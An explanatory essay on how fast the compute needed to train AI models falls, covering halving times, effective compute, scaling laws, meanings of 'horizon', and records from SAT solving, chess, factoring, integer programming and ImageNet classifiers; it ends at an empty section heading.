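# How fast the compute needed to train AI falls, and whether the rate depends on task horizon

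## What a halving time measures

Algorithmic progress in machine learning is the fall over time in the computation needed to train a model to a fixed level of performance on equal hardware. Researchers usually state its speed as a halving time, the time it takes for the computation needed to fall by half. Published halving times for image classifiers and language models range from about two months to well over a year, and much of the variation arises because studies hold different things fixed. Researchers also disagree about whether the rate depends on how soon a model gets feedback during training. A model learning to predict the next word gets feedback at once, while a model learning to run a long project may wait days for it. An influential 2020 forecast by the researcher Ajeya Cotra assumed that the computation needed for training with late feedback would fall faster.

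### Counting operations and halvings

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations (floating-point operations, or FLOP) used to train a model. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) give a rule of thumb that training a Transformer, the network design behind today's language models, takes about six operations per parameter per token of training text. Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the network, and tokens are words or fragments of words. Two of the six operations are for running the text through the network, and four are for calculating how to adjust the parameters. Training a model with one billion parameters on 20 billion tokens therefore takes about 6 × 10⁹ × 2 × 10¹⁰, or 1.2 × 10²⁰, operations. This number stays the same when chips get cheaper or faster, so it is a convenient unit for studying algorithms alone.

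The idea of holding performance fixed comes from older computer science, where a better sorting algorithm produces the same sorted list in fewer steps. Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, applied it to machine learning because gains in accuracy are hard to compare. Going from 94.99% to 99.99% is far more impressive than going from 89% to 94%, though both are gains of five points, and other benchmarks use different units. They fixed performance at the score of AlexNet, a 2012 image classifier, and counted the operations that later networks needed to reach it.

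A fall of this kind converts to a halving time as follows:

halving time = elapsed time ÷ log₂(reduction factor)

The halving time is the length of the period divided by the number of halvings, which is the base-2 logarithm of the total fall. Hernandez and Brown found a 44-fold fall between 2012 and 2019. Log₂ 44 is about 5.46, so over 84 months each halving took 15.4 months. (They report 16, which would fit a span of seven years and three months.) Several studies of language models have found a threefold fall each year, which gives a halving time of 12 ÷ 1.585, or 7.6 months. The higher of two results in Scher's *Catch-up algorithmic progress might actually be 60× per year* (2025) is a 60-fold fall each year, which gives 12 ÷ 5.91, or about two months.

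Over five years, these rates compound to savings of about 15-fold, 243-fold and 780-million-fold. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* checks its own best guess of tenfold a year in a similar way. At that rate, GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, two language models released almost six years apart, would differ a million-fold in efficiency, although their designs look fairly similar. A halving time is also calculated from only a start, an end and a ratio. One large improvement and a steady series of small ones therefore give the same halving time if they produce the same total saving over the same period, but only the steady series gives much reason to expect the rate to continue.

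### Effective compute

Developers pay in dollars, so algorithmic savings reach them together with savings on hardware. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, describe two conversions in a row. Hardware turns an investment *i* into a number of operations, f_h(i), and algorithms turn those operations into performance:

performance = f_a(f_h(i))

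If chips deliver twice the operations per dollar and algorithms need half the operations, the same result costs a quarter as much. The two rates add when expressed as halvings per month. Pilz and colleagues report that the compute for 93% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, halved every nine months between 2012 and 2022, and that AI chips doubled their operations per dollar about every two years. Since 1/9 + 1/24 is about 1/6.5, the dollar cost should have halved every six and a half months. They also report that such a training run actually cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021, a 200-fold fall in four years, or a halving every 6.3 months. The close match is probably partly coincidence, because these numbers are rough and the cost also depends on cloud prices and how well each chip is used.

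Growth in spending multiplies with efficiency gains in the same way. Effective compute is the physical compute used in a training run multiplied by the efficiency gained since a reference date. Between 2012 and 2018, cheaper chips and more spending increased the compute in the largest training runs 300,000-fold. Hernandez and Brown measured a 25-fold gain in algorithmic efficiency by 2018, so effective compute rose 7.5-million-fold. OpenAI, where both worked, compared adjusting compute for efficiency to correcting dollars for inflation, since an operation in 2019 accomplished more than one in 2012.

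Hernandez and Brown define that product by imagining the models of 2012 scaled up until they match those of 2018, with more compute, parameters and data and some tuning, "but nothing more clever than that". They call the 7.5 million more speculative than the rest of their work, with reason, because it applies a saving from one image task to the largest training runs in every field.

### Scaling laws, and savings that grow with size

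Multiplying the two numbers makes sense only if a better algorithm saves the same proportion at every size of training run. To see what that assumes, it helps to have a scaling law, a fitted formula that relates a model's performance to its size, data or compute. Kaplan and colleagues measured performance by loss, a score for how badly a model predicts the next token, and found that

L(C) = (C₀ / C)^0.050

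where C is training compute, used as well as possible, and C₀ is a constant. With so small an exponent, ten times the compute lowers the loss by only 11%, and halving the loss takes about a million times the compute. Later work usually adds a floor, because text is never fully predictable. *From Approximation to Emergence*, a 2026 textbook treatment, writes the law as L(C) = L∞ + A·C^(−α). If one subtracts the floor L∞ and plots the rest on logarithmic axes, the result is a straight line with slope −α.

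If a new method does with C operations what the old one did with 2C, the line moves to the left and keeps its slope, so the method halves the compute needed at every scale. If the new method also has a larger α, its line is steeper, so the two lines spread apart and the saving depends on the scale. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* gives the example of a method that cuts compute twofold at 10¹⁵ operations and a thousandfold at 10²⁵.

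Something like this seems to have happened when the Transformer replaced the LSTM, an older design that processes text one token at a time. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) trained small versions of both and fitted exponents of 0.093 for the Transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM. At equal loss, the saving grows as C^(1 − 0.067/0.093), or C^0.28, where C is the LSTM's compute, so it nearly doubles with every tenfold increase in C. In their runs, the Transformer needed about an eighth of the LSTM's compute at one level of loss and about a twenty-ninth at a lower one.

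If an invention saves more compute at larger scales, its saving grows every year that training budgets grow. A study that compares each year's models with an LSTM will then show steady progress even if nobody has invented anything since. Gundlach and colleagues give the example of a series of ever larger Transformers that share one further improvement, worth a constant factor of two. Their saving relative to an LSTM grows by about 63% a year, a halving time of 17 months, but their saving relative to an ordinary Transformer stays at a factor of two, which shows no progress. A halving time is therefore of little use for forecasting unless its reference algorithm and scale are stated.

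Effective compute, as usually defined, assumes that better algorithms help by the same factor at every scale. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) writes this model as capability = A × T, where A is the quality of the algorithms and T is training compute, and compares it with a deliberately extreme alternative, capability = min(A, T) × T. In the alternative, once A reaches T, further improvements to algorithms add nothing until T increases. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, considered changing exponents but left them out of their main model because they estimated the effect to be close to zero. The LSTM experiments are evidence against that choice, though they used very small networks.

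### Old results, new results and running costs

Scher separates catch-up progress from frontier progress. Catch-up progress is the fall in the compute needed to match what an earlier model could do. Researchers can calculate it from release dates, benchmark scores and estimates of training compute. It determines how soon other developers will have enough compute to reproduce a given capability. Frontier progress is the contribution of better algorithms to results that no model has yet reached.

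If every improvement were a parallel shift of the scaling line, available to everyone, one number would describe both rates. Pilz and colleagues depict progress as such a shift, which reduces the compute needed for an old result (the access effect) and improves the result from a given amount of compute (the performance effect). In practice the two rates differ for several reasons. One is distillation, in which developers train a small model on the outputs of a larger one. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of the abilities of the language model BERT for 3% of its training compute. That is about five halvings, but it was possible only because BERT already existed, and the 3% excludes the compute used to train BERT. Distillation reduces the compute needed to match an existing model, but it doesn't let developers surpass the best current model with the same compute. Followers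 also benefit from knowing that a result is possible.

Catch-up figures can err in the other direction too. Hernandez and Brown point out that nobody can observe how much compute an invention saved when it first made a capability possible. They can only guess that DQN, an early game-playing network, could easily have needed a thousand times more compute than AlphaGo to play Go as well. To measure frontier progress directly, someone in 2012 would have had to spend a 2018 budget on 2012 methods, and Scher remarks that we would be measuring catch-up when we looked back at that run. The usual workaround is to train a family of small models with the old methods and extrapolate their scaling law.

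Halving times for training compute do not cover inference, which is running the finished model. A developer pays for training once and for inference every time someone uses the model. In image classification, the compute needed for inference fell at a similar rate to training compute, with a halving time that Hernandez and Brown put at about 15 months. For language models, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) found in *The Price of Progress* that the price of reaching a given benchmark score fell five- to tenfold a year. After accounting for cheaper hardware and competition between sellers, they attributed a fall of about threefold a year to algorithms.

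Threefold is also a common estimate for training, but the match is misleading. Byrnes (2026), in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, compares three well-known figures, equivalent to halving times of 8, 6 and 7½ months, and notes that they cannot confirm one another because two are for training and one is for inference. Byrnes, who disclaims expertise in the subject, attributes the inference figure mostly to distillation.

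A method can even reduce training compute by increasing inference compute. Reasoning models, which write out long intermediate steps before they answer, reach scores that would otherwise take about ten times the pretraining compute, according to an estimate cited by Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, but they need much more compute to run. A study that counts only training operations would record the saving and miss the added inference compute. This matters for forecasts of automated research, because the number of AI researchers at work depends on inference compute. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) models automated research in terms of inference compute, but the literature he draws on for his rate of efficiency progress includes studies of training.

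### Three meanings of "horizon"

Researchers use "horizon" for three different quantities. Most people would say that salting a ham has a longer horizon than salting a soup, because the cook can taste the soup within seconds but finds out only months later whether the ham has the right amount of salt.

In reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and error from rewards, the horizon length is the number of steps over which the algorithm credits an action for later rewards. The designer sets it through a discount factor. With a factor of 0.99 per step, a reward 100 steps away counts for about 37% as much as an immediate one. If a program is learning to cure ham, the horizon has to cover the whole time from salting the ham to first slicing it for the algorithm to connect the two.

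Cotra's effective horizon length is how much experience, in subjective seconds, it takes to tell whether a small change to the model helps or hurts. Delayed feedback lengthens it, but so do the other factors Cotra lists in a passage that AI Futures Project's *Beyond The Last Horizon* quotes: sparse and noisy signals, chance in the consequences of an action, and rare situations that matter a great deal. Changing the salt in a soup by a few grains could therefore have a long effective horizon even though the feedback is instant, because it might take hundreds of tastings to notice a difference.

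METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, uses "time horizon" to mean the length of task, measured by the time a skilled human needs, that a finished model completes with a given success rate, usually 50%. Tadepalli reports that this length has doubled every four to seven months on software and research tasks. That doubling time tracks growth in what models can do while their training compute also grows, so by itself it doesn't measure how fast the compute needed for a fixed result falls. Cotra's quantity and METR's are defined differently, but AI Futures Project proposes a causal link between them. Its hypothesis is that models fail at long tasks because developers train them mostly on short ones that are easy to grade.

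Cotra's framework multiplies the data a model needs by its effective horizon length, so training with late feedback can take many times more compute than training with quick feedback. Algorithmic progress offsets a tenfold difference in about 27 months if compute needs halve every 8 months, and in 53 months if they halve every 16. A forecast that assumes the faster rate for long-horizon training therefore gives an earlier date for AI systems that can manage long projects.

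## Records from chess, factoring, optimization and other older fields

Programmers kept records of chess ratings and solver speeds for decades before anyone calculated a halving time for a neural network. In *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains*, Katja Grace (2013) collected such records for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit, as a rough guide to how quickly an AI system might improve once its progress depended on better algorithms. Her main conclusion is that gains from algorithms were 50 to 100% as large as gains from hardware. She calls the report "a collection of first glances", and it concentrates on fields where improvement is easy to measure.

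### From logic puzzles to speech recognition

Boolean satisfiability (SAT) is the problem of finding true-or-false values that make a logical formula true, or showing that none exist. SAT solvers compete every year or two on published problems with a time limit. Grace compared the best times from the 2007, 2009 and 2011 competitions. The first two used the same processors, and the third used similar ones. On 189 industrial and hand-made problems that appeared in consecutive competitions, the best time fell by an average of 35% in two years, or 19% a year. On randomly generated problems, it fell by 12% a year for the fastest-solved problems of each type and 29% for the slowest. Her summary gives a range of 5–15% a year, which is lower than most of these figures.

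Individual problems varied widely around these averages. Some took almost as long as they had two years earlier, some took a tiny fraction of the time, and a few took two to ten times longer. Hard problems improved most. Those that had first taken over 100 seconds sped up by 24% a year, and those that had taken less than a second sped up by 9%. The halving time also depends on which average is used. If the ratios of new time to old time were spread evenly between zero and one, their ordinary mean would be 0.5, which gives a halving time of two years. Their geometric mean, which suits ratios better, would be 0.37, which gives a halving time of under 17 months.

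Chess programs gained about 50 Elo points a year over four decades. A player with a 100-point lead is expected to win almost two games in three. Grace tried to work out how much of the gain came from faster computers, but her sources disagreed about how many points a doubling of speed adds. An older textbook estimate was that a program needs six times the speed to look one level deeper, and that the extra level adds about 200 points for a weak program and less for a strong one. Users of chess forums put a doubling of processor speed at 60 points. A Swedish ratings list's move to faster machines in 2008 suggested between 0 and 30. Grace concluded that hardware was responsible for roughly half of all progress, but described the estimates as very noisy.

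Go programs improved by about one stone a year over three decades, a stone being the unit of handicap a stronger player gives a weaker one. The gains were uneven. In a prize contest against strong teenage players, the handicap programs needed fell from 17 stones to 13 in one year, but during another period it did not change for three years. Doubling a program's computing power added around 100 Elo points, with diminishing returns. Here too, she thought hardware might explain half the progress.

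For physics simulations she relied on a 2004 report written to win support for large simulations, and she warned that its authors had probably picked examples that showed progress. In simulations of magnetic fusion, software and hardware contributed about equally. According to the report, faster computers sped up simulations of spin systems (models of many tiny interacting magnets) a thousandfold between 1970 and 1995, and better algorithms sped them up a further ten-million-fold.

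Mixed integer programming is the search for the best plan when some quantities have to be whole numbers, such as how many trucks to send where. Robert Bixby, who helped develop the leading commercial solvers, tested versions of one of them, CPLEX, dating from 1991 to 2007 on 1,852 real problems, apparently all on one machine. Speed roughly doubled every year. Progress in linear programming, the simpler case without the whole-number requirement, was less regular. Better algorithms made solving one class of problems 3,300 times faster in the years before 2004, but hardly any faster between 2004 and 2011.

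For machine learning, Grace had only accuracy scores. The share of sentence structure that programs parsed correctly rose from 60–77% in 1989 to 90% in 1992, and then slowly to 93% by 2008. Nobody had recorded the computation behind these results. She also quotes an email from the computer scientist Yann LeCun about AlexNet's victory in 2012, when its error rate was 15% and its rivals' was 25%. LeCun called the method "my good old convolutional net" and attributed its success to a very efficient implementation on graphics chips, a large dataset and months of tuning. A good part of AlexNet's improvement therefore came from more computation, though on a chart of accuracy it looks like an advance in algorithms.

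### Factoring, and what AI Impacts added

AI Impacts, a project that researches the future of AI, has two pages on these results. One of them, *Trends in algorithmic progress* (2017), consists mostly of excerpts from Grace's report, so a forecaster who cites both is citing one study twice. The page repeats her figure of 50 to 100% "with low confidence", and adds that the group had not recently examined the topic carefully and that her points leave out everything since 2013.

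The group revised her factoring work more thoroughly. Factoring a number means splitting it into primes, and much encryption depends on this being hard for large numbers. She had found that the longest number anyone could factor grew by about 5.5 digits a year, to 222 digits. AI Impacts' *Progress in general purpose factoring* gives the record as 232 digits and reports two rates, about 6 digits a year between 1988 and 2009 and about 4.5 a year since 1970. The second rate is lower partly because it is calculated through 2017, and nobody had set a record since 2009.

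Neither rate measures algorithmic progress alone. The computing used for record factorings grew about ten-thousand-fold between 1990 and 2010, while computing per dollar grew perhaps a hundred-thousand-fold. The records show roughly what a fixed budget could achieve, and AI Impacts was unsure how much of the gain came from hardware. Separating the effects of hardware and algorithms would require knowing how much more computation each extra digit takes.

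Later records allow a rough estimate of how fast the computation needed for factoring has fallen. *Integer Factoring Records*, a list on the site of the French laboratory Loria, shows that the record reached 240 digits in December 2019 and 250 in February 2020. Scientific American's *Was this record-setting encryption crack a fluke—or the new normal?* reports that an engineer named Eric Lu factored a 260-digit number in September 2026 and gave very few details of how. The record rose from 232 digits to 260 in almost 17 years, or 1.7 digits a year. Emmanuel Thomé, who worked on the 250-digit number, told the magazine that 260 digits should take about three times as much computation as 250. If computation also triples every ten digits between 232 and 250, the 250-digit number should have taken about seven times as much as the 232-digit one. The 232-digit number took almost 2,000 years of work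 for a single processor core of its time, and the 250-digit one took about 2,700 core-years, according to the French research group CARAMBA. The core-years needed to factor a number of a given size therefore fell about fivefold in ten years, which is a halving roughly every four years, and faster cores account for some of that fall.

### Separating algorithms from hardware

In the phrase "fifty to one hundred percent as large", Grace compares gains on whatever scale a field uses, whether Elo points, stones or orders of magnitude of speed. Suppose hardware makes a calculation 100 times faster over some period. If algorithmic gains are 100% as large, they make it another 100 times faster, for 10,000 times in all; if they are 50% as large, another ten times faster, for 1,000 times in all.

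In most fields she had no direct measurement of the algorithms' share, so she estimated how much of the total improvement faster machines would have produced and attributed the rest to algorithms. Any error in the hardware estimate therefore becomes an error of the same size in the algorithms' share. She suggested that finding old programs and running them on modern machines would be more reliable.

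Fichte, Hecher and Szeider (2020), in *A Time Leap Challenge for SAT-Solving*, ran old SAT solvers on a new machine and new solvers on an old one. The old solvers dated from 1996 to 2003 and the new ones from 2016 to 2019. The old machine was a Pentium III from 1999, and the new one had a 2019 server processor. Each solver had 900 seconds for each of 200 problems. The three new solvers on the old machine solved 77, 98 and 106 problems, and the three old solvers on the new machine solved 71, 76 and 93. Fichte and colleagues concluded that algorithms had contributed at least as much as hardware to progress in SAT solving.

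Their full results also show why dividing progress into a hardware share and an algorithm share can be misleading, since the shares depend on which is upgraded first. On average, the old solvers finished 53 problems on the old machine and 80 on the new one, while the new solvers finished 94 and 191. Two decades of progress in both therefore added 138 problems. If the machine is upgraded first, hardware adds 27 and algorithms add the other 111, or 80% of the total. If the solvers are upgraded first, algorithms add only 41, or 30%. The gain from better hardware also varied greatly between solvers. Grasp, from 1996, and MapleSat, from 2019, finished 73 and 77 problems on the old machine, but 76 and 195 on the new one.

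The researchers left out solvers that run on many processors at once, because the old machine couldn't run them, so the experiment understates how much hardware has contributed. They also left out solvers from before the late 1990s, so the experiment doesn't capture what specialists call a revolution in the field, when programs began to learn from their dead ends. The experiment counted solved problems instead of measuring speed, so the result gives no halving time.

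For chess, the nearest equivalent is a ratings list that tests engines on equal hardware. The best engine of 2006, Rybka 1.1, was rated 256 points below the best engine of 2013. Almost all of the gain came in a single jump in 2008, with a new version of Rybka. The Swedish ratings list adopted that version and faster machines at the same time, so its ratings alone could not show which of the two had helped.

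Factoring provides a similar test, though nobody planned it. In 1990 the best method was the quadratic sieve, and its record was 116 digits. Paderborn University's *cuda-mpqs* runs that method on modern graphics chips, and in July 2026 it factored a 155-digit number, apparently the largest ever factored with a quadratic sieve. A newer method, the number field sieve, had reached 174 digits by 2003, so the newer algorithm factored a larger number on machines more than two decades older. The comparison is a little unfair because the Paderborn program began as a proof of concept. The quadratic sieve is still among the best methods for numbers of around 100 digits, so the number field sieve saves little computation at that size. At 250 digits it saves an enormous amount, much as the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM grows with scale.

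### The integer-programming series

Integer programming is the only older field with a suitable long record, because its solvers came out as dated commercial releases that anyone can run side by side on one machine. Hernandez and Brown extended the series that Grace had used. From 1996 to 2017, the time the best commercial solver needed on a set of 1,892 problems halved every 13 months. This compounds to a speedup of about 700,000-fold from software alone, compared with about 1,500-fold from Moore's law, the steady improvement in chips.

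They list several reasons for caution. Bixby designed the benchmark and did the analysis while he ran Gurobi, a company that sells one of the solvers, so he had an incentive to show large gains. The test also stopped each attempt after 30,000 seconds, a little over eight hours, and recorded that time for every unsolved problem. Older solvers hit the limit more often, so their times were understated more and the true speedup is probably larger. Finally, they knew of no related field with faster measured progress over the period.

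Bixby's way of combining results also pushes the rate higher. He measures the total time for all the problems, so the slowest problems dominate, and in the SAT competitions performance improved most on the slow problems. He might have found slower progress if he had weighted every problem equally, as Grace did for SAT.

Progress was also less steady than a halving time of 13 months suggests. *The Mathematics of László Lovász* (2023) reproduces a chart by Bixby in which a single release of CPLEX, labeled "Mining Theoretical Backlog", brought an almost tenfold speedup. At the average rate, a tenfold gain would have taken three and a half years. The programmers had added cutting planes, which are extra constraints that rule out fractional answers without excluding any whole-number ones, and some supporting features. Part of the progress therefore came from turning a backlog of existing mathematics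 into code, and such a backlog can run out.

Estimates for more recent years are, if anything, lower. A 2022 study by Koch and colleagues, which *Algorithmic progress in language models* summarizes, compared solvers from 2020 with those from around 2001. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) draws on that study and a later review, and puts the total speedup since the early 2000s, including hardware gains, at three to six orders of magnitude. Over two decades, that means solve time halved every 12 to 24 months. Algorithms alone must have improved more slowly, so the 13-month rate is hard to reconcile with all but the very top of this range.

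### Thirteen to thirty-six months

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, thought the results from the six fields were consistent with a halving time of 13 to 36 months. Cotra reports his view in her 2020 forecast, in a passage quoted in the Astral Codex Ten post *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* She had decided not to examine Grace's report in detail because it mostly predates deep learning and its results are hard to translate into falls in computation for a fixed task. The passage gives no calculation for Christiano's range. The 36-month end may come from assuming that hardware doubles in speed every 18 months and that algorithmic gains are half as large. The 13-month end may come from integer programs, which have the same halving time.

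How well the range fits depends on which records one converts. Converting the chess record requires a value in Elo points for a doubling of speed. At 60 points per doubling, the 256 points gained on equal hardware in about seven years equal 4.3 doublings, which gives a halving time of 20 months. At 30 points per doubling, the halving time is 10 months. Little of the Go record can be converted, because its unit is a handicap stone and many of the programs ran on unknown hardware, and the machine-learning scores can't be converted at all.

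| Record | Halving time | How the problems came to be measured |
|---|---|---|
| SAT competitions, industrial and hand-made problems, 2007–2011 | about 40 months | Organizers chose them before the results |
| SAT competitions, random problems, 2007–2011 | 24 to 65 months | Organizers chose them before the results |
| Chess engines on equal hardware, 2006–2013 | 10 to 20 months | A running ratings list |
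| Factoring, 2009–2020 | over 50 months | The numbers came from the list of an earlier contest |
| Spin-system simulations, 1970–1995 | 13 months | Advocates cited them as a success |
| Integer programs, 1991–2007 | 12 months | The field drew attention through its speedups |
| Integer programs, 1996–2017 | 13 months | The same, with a vendor's benchmark |

Several of the slower results fall outside Christiano's range. Grace summarizes progress on SAT as 5–15% a year, which implies a halving time of 5 to 14 years. Christiano's range describes the faster fields reasonably well but is too optimistic as a summary of all the results she collected.

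### Fields that people noticed because they improved

The figures of 12 and 13 months come from fields that people picked after the improvement had happened. Because of this problem, Grace advised readers to treat many of her estimates "as being optimistic rather than representative". She trusted competitions more than retrospective surveys, and problems that researchers picked early more than those picked after some progress.

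For SAT, solving times on problems picked to illustrate progress can be compared with times on problems chosen in advance. The computer scientist João Marques-Silva gathered the first kind to show how fast the field was moving. One of his problems took 1,805 seconds in 1994 and 0.11 seconds in 1996, a speedup of about 16,000-fold, which means the time halved about every seven weeks. In the SAT competitions, where organizers had to choose problems in advance, the time for industrial and hand-made problems took more than three years to halve. Some of the gap may reflect rapid change in the early 1990s or the hardware behind his figures, which is unclear. But his list also includes a problem that no solver had finished within the time limit by 2001, so the measured rate depends heavily on which problem is chosen.

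Chess does not fully fit the pattern. Nobody chose the engines on the ratings list for their progress, yet their halving time may be as short as 10 months. That result depends on one jump within a short window, with virtually no progress on the list before or after it.

Sherry and Thompson (2021), in *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve*, aimed for a broader sample. Advisers to the US president had claimed in 2010 that in many areas algorithms had far outpaced processors, and Sherry and Thompson objected that the evidence came from linear solvers alone. They went through 57 textbooks and 1,137 research papers and identified 113 families of algorithms, where a family is a set of methods that give exact solutions to the same problem. This sample is also selected, because a textbook author had to think a family important enough to discuss, but a family could be included without having improved.

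They counted as an improvement any new algorithm that lowers the worst-case number of steps as a problem grows, for example from n² to n log n. The yearly rate then follows from the steps that the old and new algorithms need at a given problem size n:

yearly improvement = (old steps ÷ new steps)^(1/years) − 1

Nearly half of the families had improved little or not at all. Another 14% had improved by more than 1,000% a year, generally because someone replaced an algorithm whose number of steps grows exponentially with problem size with one whose number of steps grows as a power of problem size. The median family improved by 6% a year for problems of size one thousand (a halving time of about 12 years), 15% for one million (about 5 years) and 28% for one billion (about 34 months). At a size of one million, 30% of the families had improved faster than hardware, and at one billion 43% had. The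 median family improved far more slowly than integer programming, and most of the difference between its three rates comes from problem size.

Within a family, progress comes in a few large steps. For example, the known method for finding the stretch of a list of n numbers with the largest sum took n³ steps in 1977, and by 1982 there was one that took n. For a list of a million numbers, that is a trillionfold saving in five years, or a halving every six weeks. No algorithm in the four decades since has improved on how the number of steps grows with n, because any method has to read the whole list. The measured rate of progress therefore depends heavily on which years are studied. The curves for SAT and integer programs are smooth partly because they average over hundreds of problems, and progress on each problem jumps at different times.

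Sherry and Thompson's survey doesn't cover neural networks because it leaves out methods that give approximate answers. Their measure also ignores constant factors, though this made almost no difference in the roughly two-thirds of families where they could count the actual steps. More seriously, they counted any move from one exponential algorithm to another as no improvement, reasoning that neither could finish a large problem. All known algorithms for integer programming take exponential time in the worst case, so by this measure the field has made no progress, even though solvers became hundreds of thousands of times faster on the problems that companies bring to it.

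## Retraining models to match an old result

Old neural networks, like old integer-programming solvers, can run on new machines, because researchers publish the networks' designs and others rebuild them in current software. Hernandez and Brown used these rebuilt networks to measure progress in image recognition. They compared 16 classifiers by the number of operations each needed when training from scratch to match AlexNet's accuracy.

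### From AlexNet to EfficientNet

Their target was 79.1% top-5 accuracy on ImageNet, which means that the right label is among a network's five best guesses for 79.1% of the photographs in a test set. Their own copy of AlexNet reached this score. (AlexNet's inventors had reported 83.0%, but not every paper scored a single central crop of each photograph, as Hernandez and Brown did.) The later networks learned from the same photographs, mostly with the settings that PyTorch, a popular software library, suggests for its example models. For each network they multiplied three numbers:

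training compute = operations per image × images per pass × passes needed to reach the target

AlexNet needed 90 passes through the 1.28 million training photographs, at 0.77 billion operations per image. EfficientNet-b0, from 2019, needed only 4 passes to match AlexNet's result, at 0.39 billion operations per image. It therefore used about 44 times less compute, since (90 × 0.77) ÷ (4 × 0.39) ≈ 44. Over the same seven years, Moore's law would have made the hardware about 11 times cheaper.

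The trend line runs through the cheapest network at each date, and only six of the 16 were ever the cheapest:

| Network | Year | Passes needed | Operations per image (billions) | Saving relative to AlexNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 2012 | 90 | 0.77 | 1 |
| GoogLeNet | 2014 | 8 | 2.00 | 4.3 |
| MobileNet v1 | 2017 | 11 | 0.57 | 11 |
| ShuffleNet v1 | 2017 | 24 | 0.14 | 21 |
| ShuffleNet v2 | 2018 | 20 | 0.14 | 25 |
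| EfficientNet-b0 | 2019 | 4 | 0.39 | 44 |

GoogLeNet used more compute per image than AlexNet but matched its accuracy in less than a tenth of the passes over the training data. ShuffleNet needed more passes than GoogLeNet but used very little compute per image. Progress was less even than a halving every 16 months suggests. No network in the sample beat GoogLeNet until 2017, and four of the six points fall in the last three years covered.

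### How much the target matters

AlexNet's accuracy is easy for a modern network to match, which favors small networks. Three of the six networks that set the trend are versions of MobileNet and ShuffleNet, both designed for mobile devices. ResNet-50, a widely copied design from 2015, cut training compute only 2.2-fold, about half as much as GoogLeNet had a year earlier. This was partly because ResNet-50 was larger than the target required. When Hernandez and Brown shrank it to suit the target, its efficiency rose another 2.1-fold, which would have put it slightly ahead of GoogLeNet.

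VGG-11 did even worse by this measure, needing more compute than AlexNet at every accuracy AlexNet could reach. But it eventually reached 86.8%, nearly eight points above AlexNet's best. Fixing the target at AlexNet's score hides gains of this kind.

Small changes to the accuracy target also affect the measured saving. AlexNet reached 78.8% after 62 passes and gained the last 0.3 points in the other 28. If its inventors had stopped at 62, the measured saving would have been 30-fold instead of 44-fold. The halving time is less sensitive because it depends on the logarithm of the saving. Over seven years, it would have risen from 15.4 months to 17.1. The dates matter about as much. The paper's table of results gives the period as six years, and a 44-fold saving over six years is a halving every 13 months.

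Hernandez and Brown were concerned that the rate might depend heavily on the level of performance they chose, so they also made a "shallow investigation" at ResNet-50's level, 92.9%. EfficientNet-b1, a larger relative of the network in the table, reached it with a tenth of the compute. They put the halving time at 17 months and were surprised that it was so close to 16. A tenfold saving over the four years they list works out at about 14 months, which is still close. This is some evidence that the rate doesn't depend heavily on the threshold, but both comparisons use ImageNet and end with an EfficientNet.

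Changing the task made a much bigger difference. For translation from English to French, they retrained nothing and worked from published estimates of compute. Seq2Seq, a system from 2014, took about 4.0 × 10¹⁹ operations to train. The smaller version of the original Transformer took 3.3 × 10¹⁸ for its whole run in 2017, and its inventors told them that it matched Seq2Seq about 20% of the way through. The saving is therefore

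4.0 × 10¹⁹ ÷ (0.20 × 3.3 × 10¹⁸) ≈ 61

in three years, a halving every six months. A second comparison, with a stronger translation system called GNMT, gave a ninefold saving in one year, or a halving every four months. Both comparisons end with the Transformer, probably the most successful new design of the decade, so they mostly measure a single large step. The paper's figure for Go is also a halving every four months, and its figure for the video game Dota 2 is faster still, but each covers a year or less of work by one research group.

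### What the count leaves out

Better chips can't explain the savings in the ImageNet comparison, and neither can better data, because all the networks trained on the same photographs. Tuning is harder to hold fixed. With PyTorch's usual settings, many networks reached AlexNet's accuracy on the 31st pass through the photographs, because the learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the network) dropped tenfold at that point. Hernandez and Brown replaced the sudden drops with a smooth decline for every network except AlexNet. This often improved the measured efficiency by a factor of two to four, without meaningfully changing final accuracy.

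A factor of two to four is one or two halvings, out of about five and a half in the whole trend. If ShuffleNet v2 gained that much, its 25-fold saving would have been only 6- to 12-fold under the old schedule, and the halving time up to 2018 would have been 20 to 27 months instead of under 16. The last point on the trend, EfficientNet, also used an adjusted schedule. Its developers supplied the figures from a run in which they had shortened the warm-up, the gradual start to training, from five passes through the training data to one. EfficientNet reached the target in four passes, which it could hardly have done with a five-pass warm-up. However, the later networks still had less tuning for this target than AlexNet, which was built for it, and more tuning could only have increased their savings.

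The count also covers only the final training run. EfficientNet came partly from an automated search through many possible designs, and the 44-fold figure excludes the compute used for that search and for failed experiments. Some improvements let a network train well under a wide range of settings, which saves researchers many trial runs, but the count leaves out those savings too.

Training costs also fall for reasons that a count of operations doesn't measure. In DAWNBench, a contest that began in 2017, the initial cost of training a network to ResNet-50's accuracy was $2,323. Entrants cut it to $12.60, a 184-fold reduction, while the number of operations needed to reach that accuracy fell only tenfold over several years. The rest of the saving came from cheaper cloud computing, better chips and programs that used more of the chips' capacity.

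Hernandez and Brown acknowledge most of these limits. They had few data points on a few tasks, all of which had attracted heavy investment and seen obvious progress, so they say it is unclear whether the rates apply to other tasks. They also decline to predict whether the trend will continue, though they suggest that efficiency doubling only every five years would be a clear sign of a slowdown. Overall, they think their estimate is too low, mainly because it leaves out the compute that AlexNet itself saved, and they suggest that such first-time achievements could improve efficiency 100-fold or more.

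### A 1989 network on a laptop

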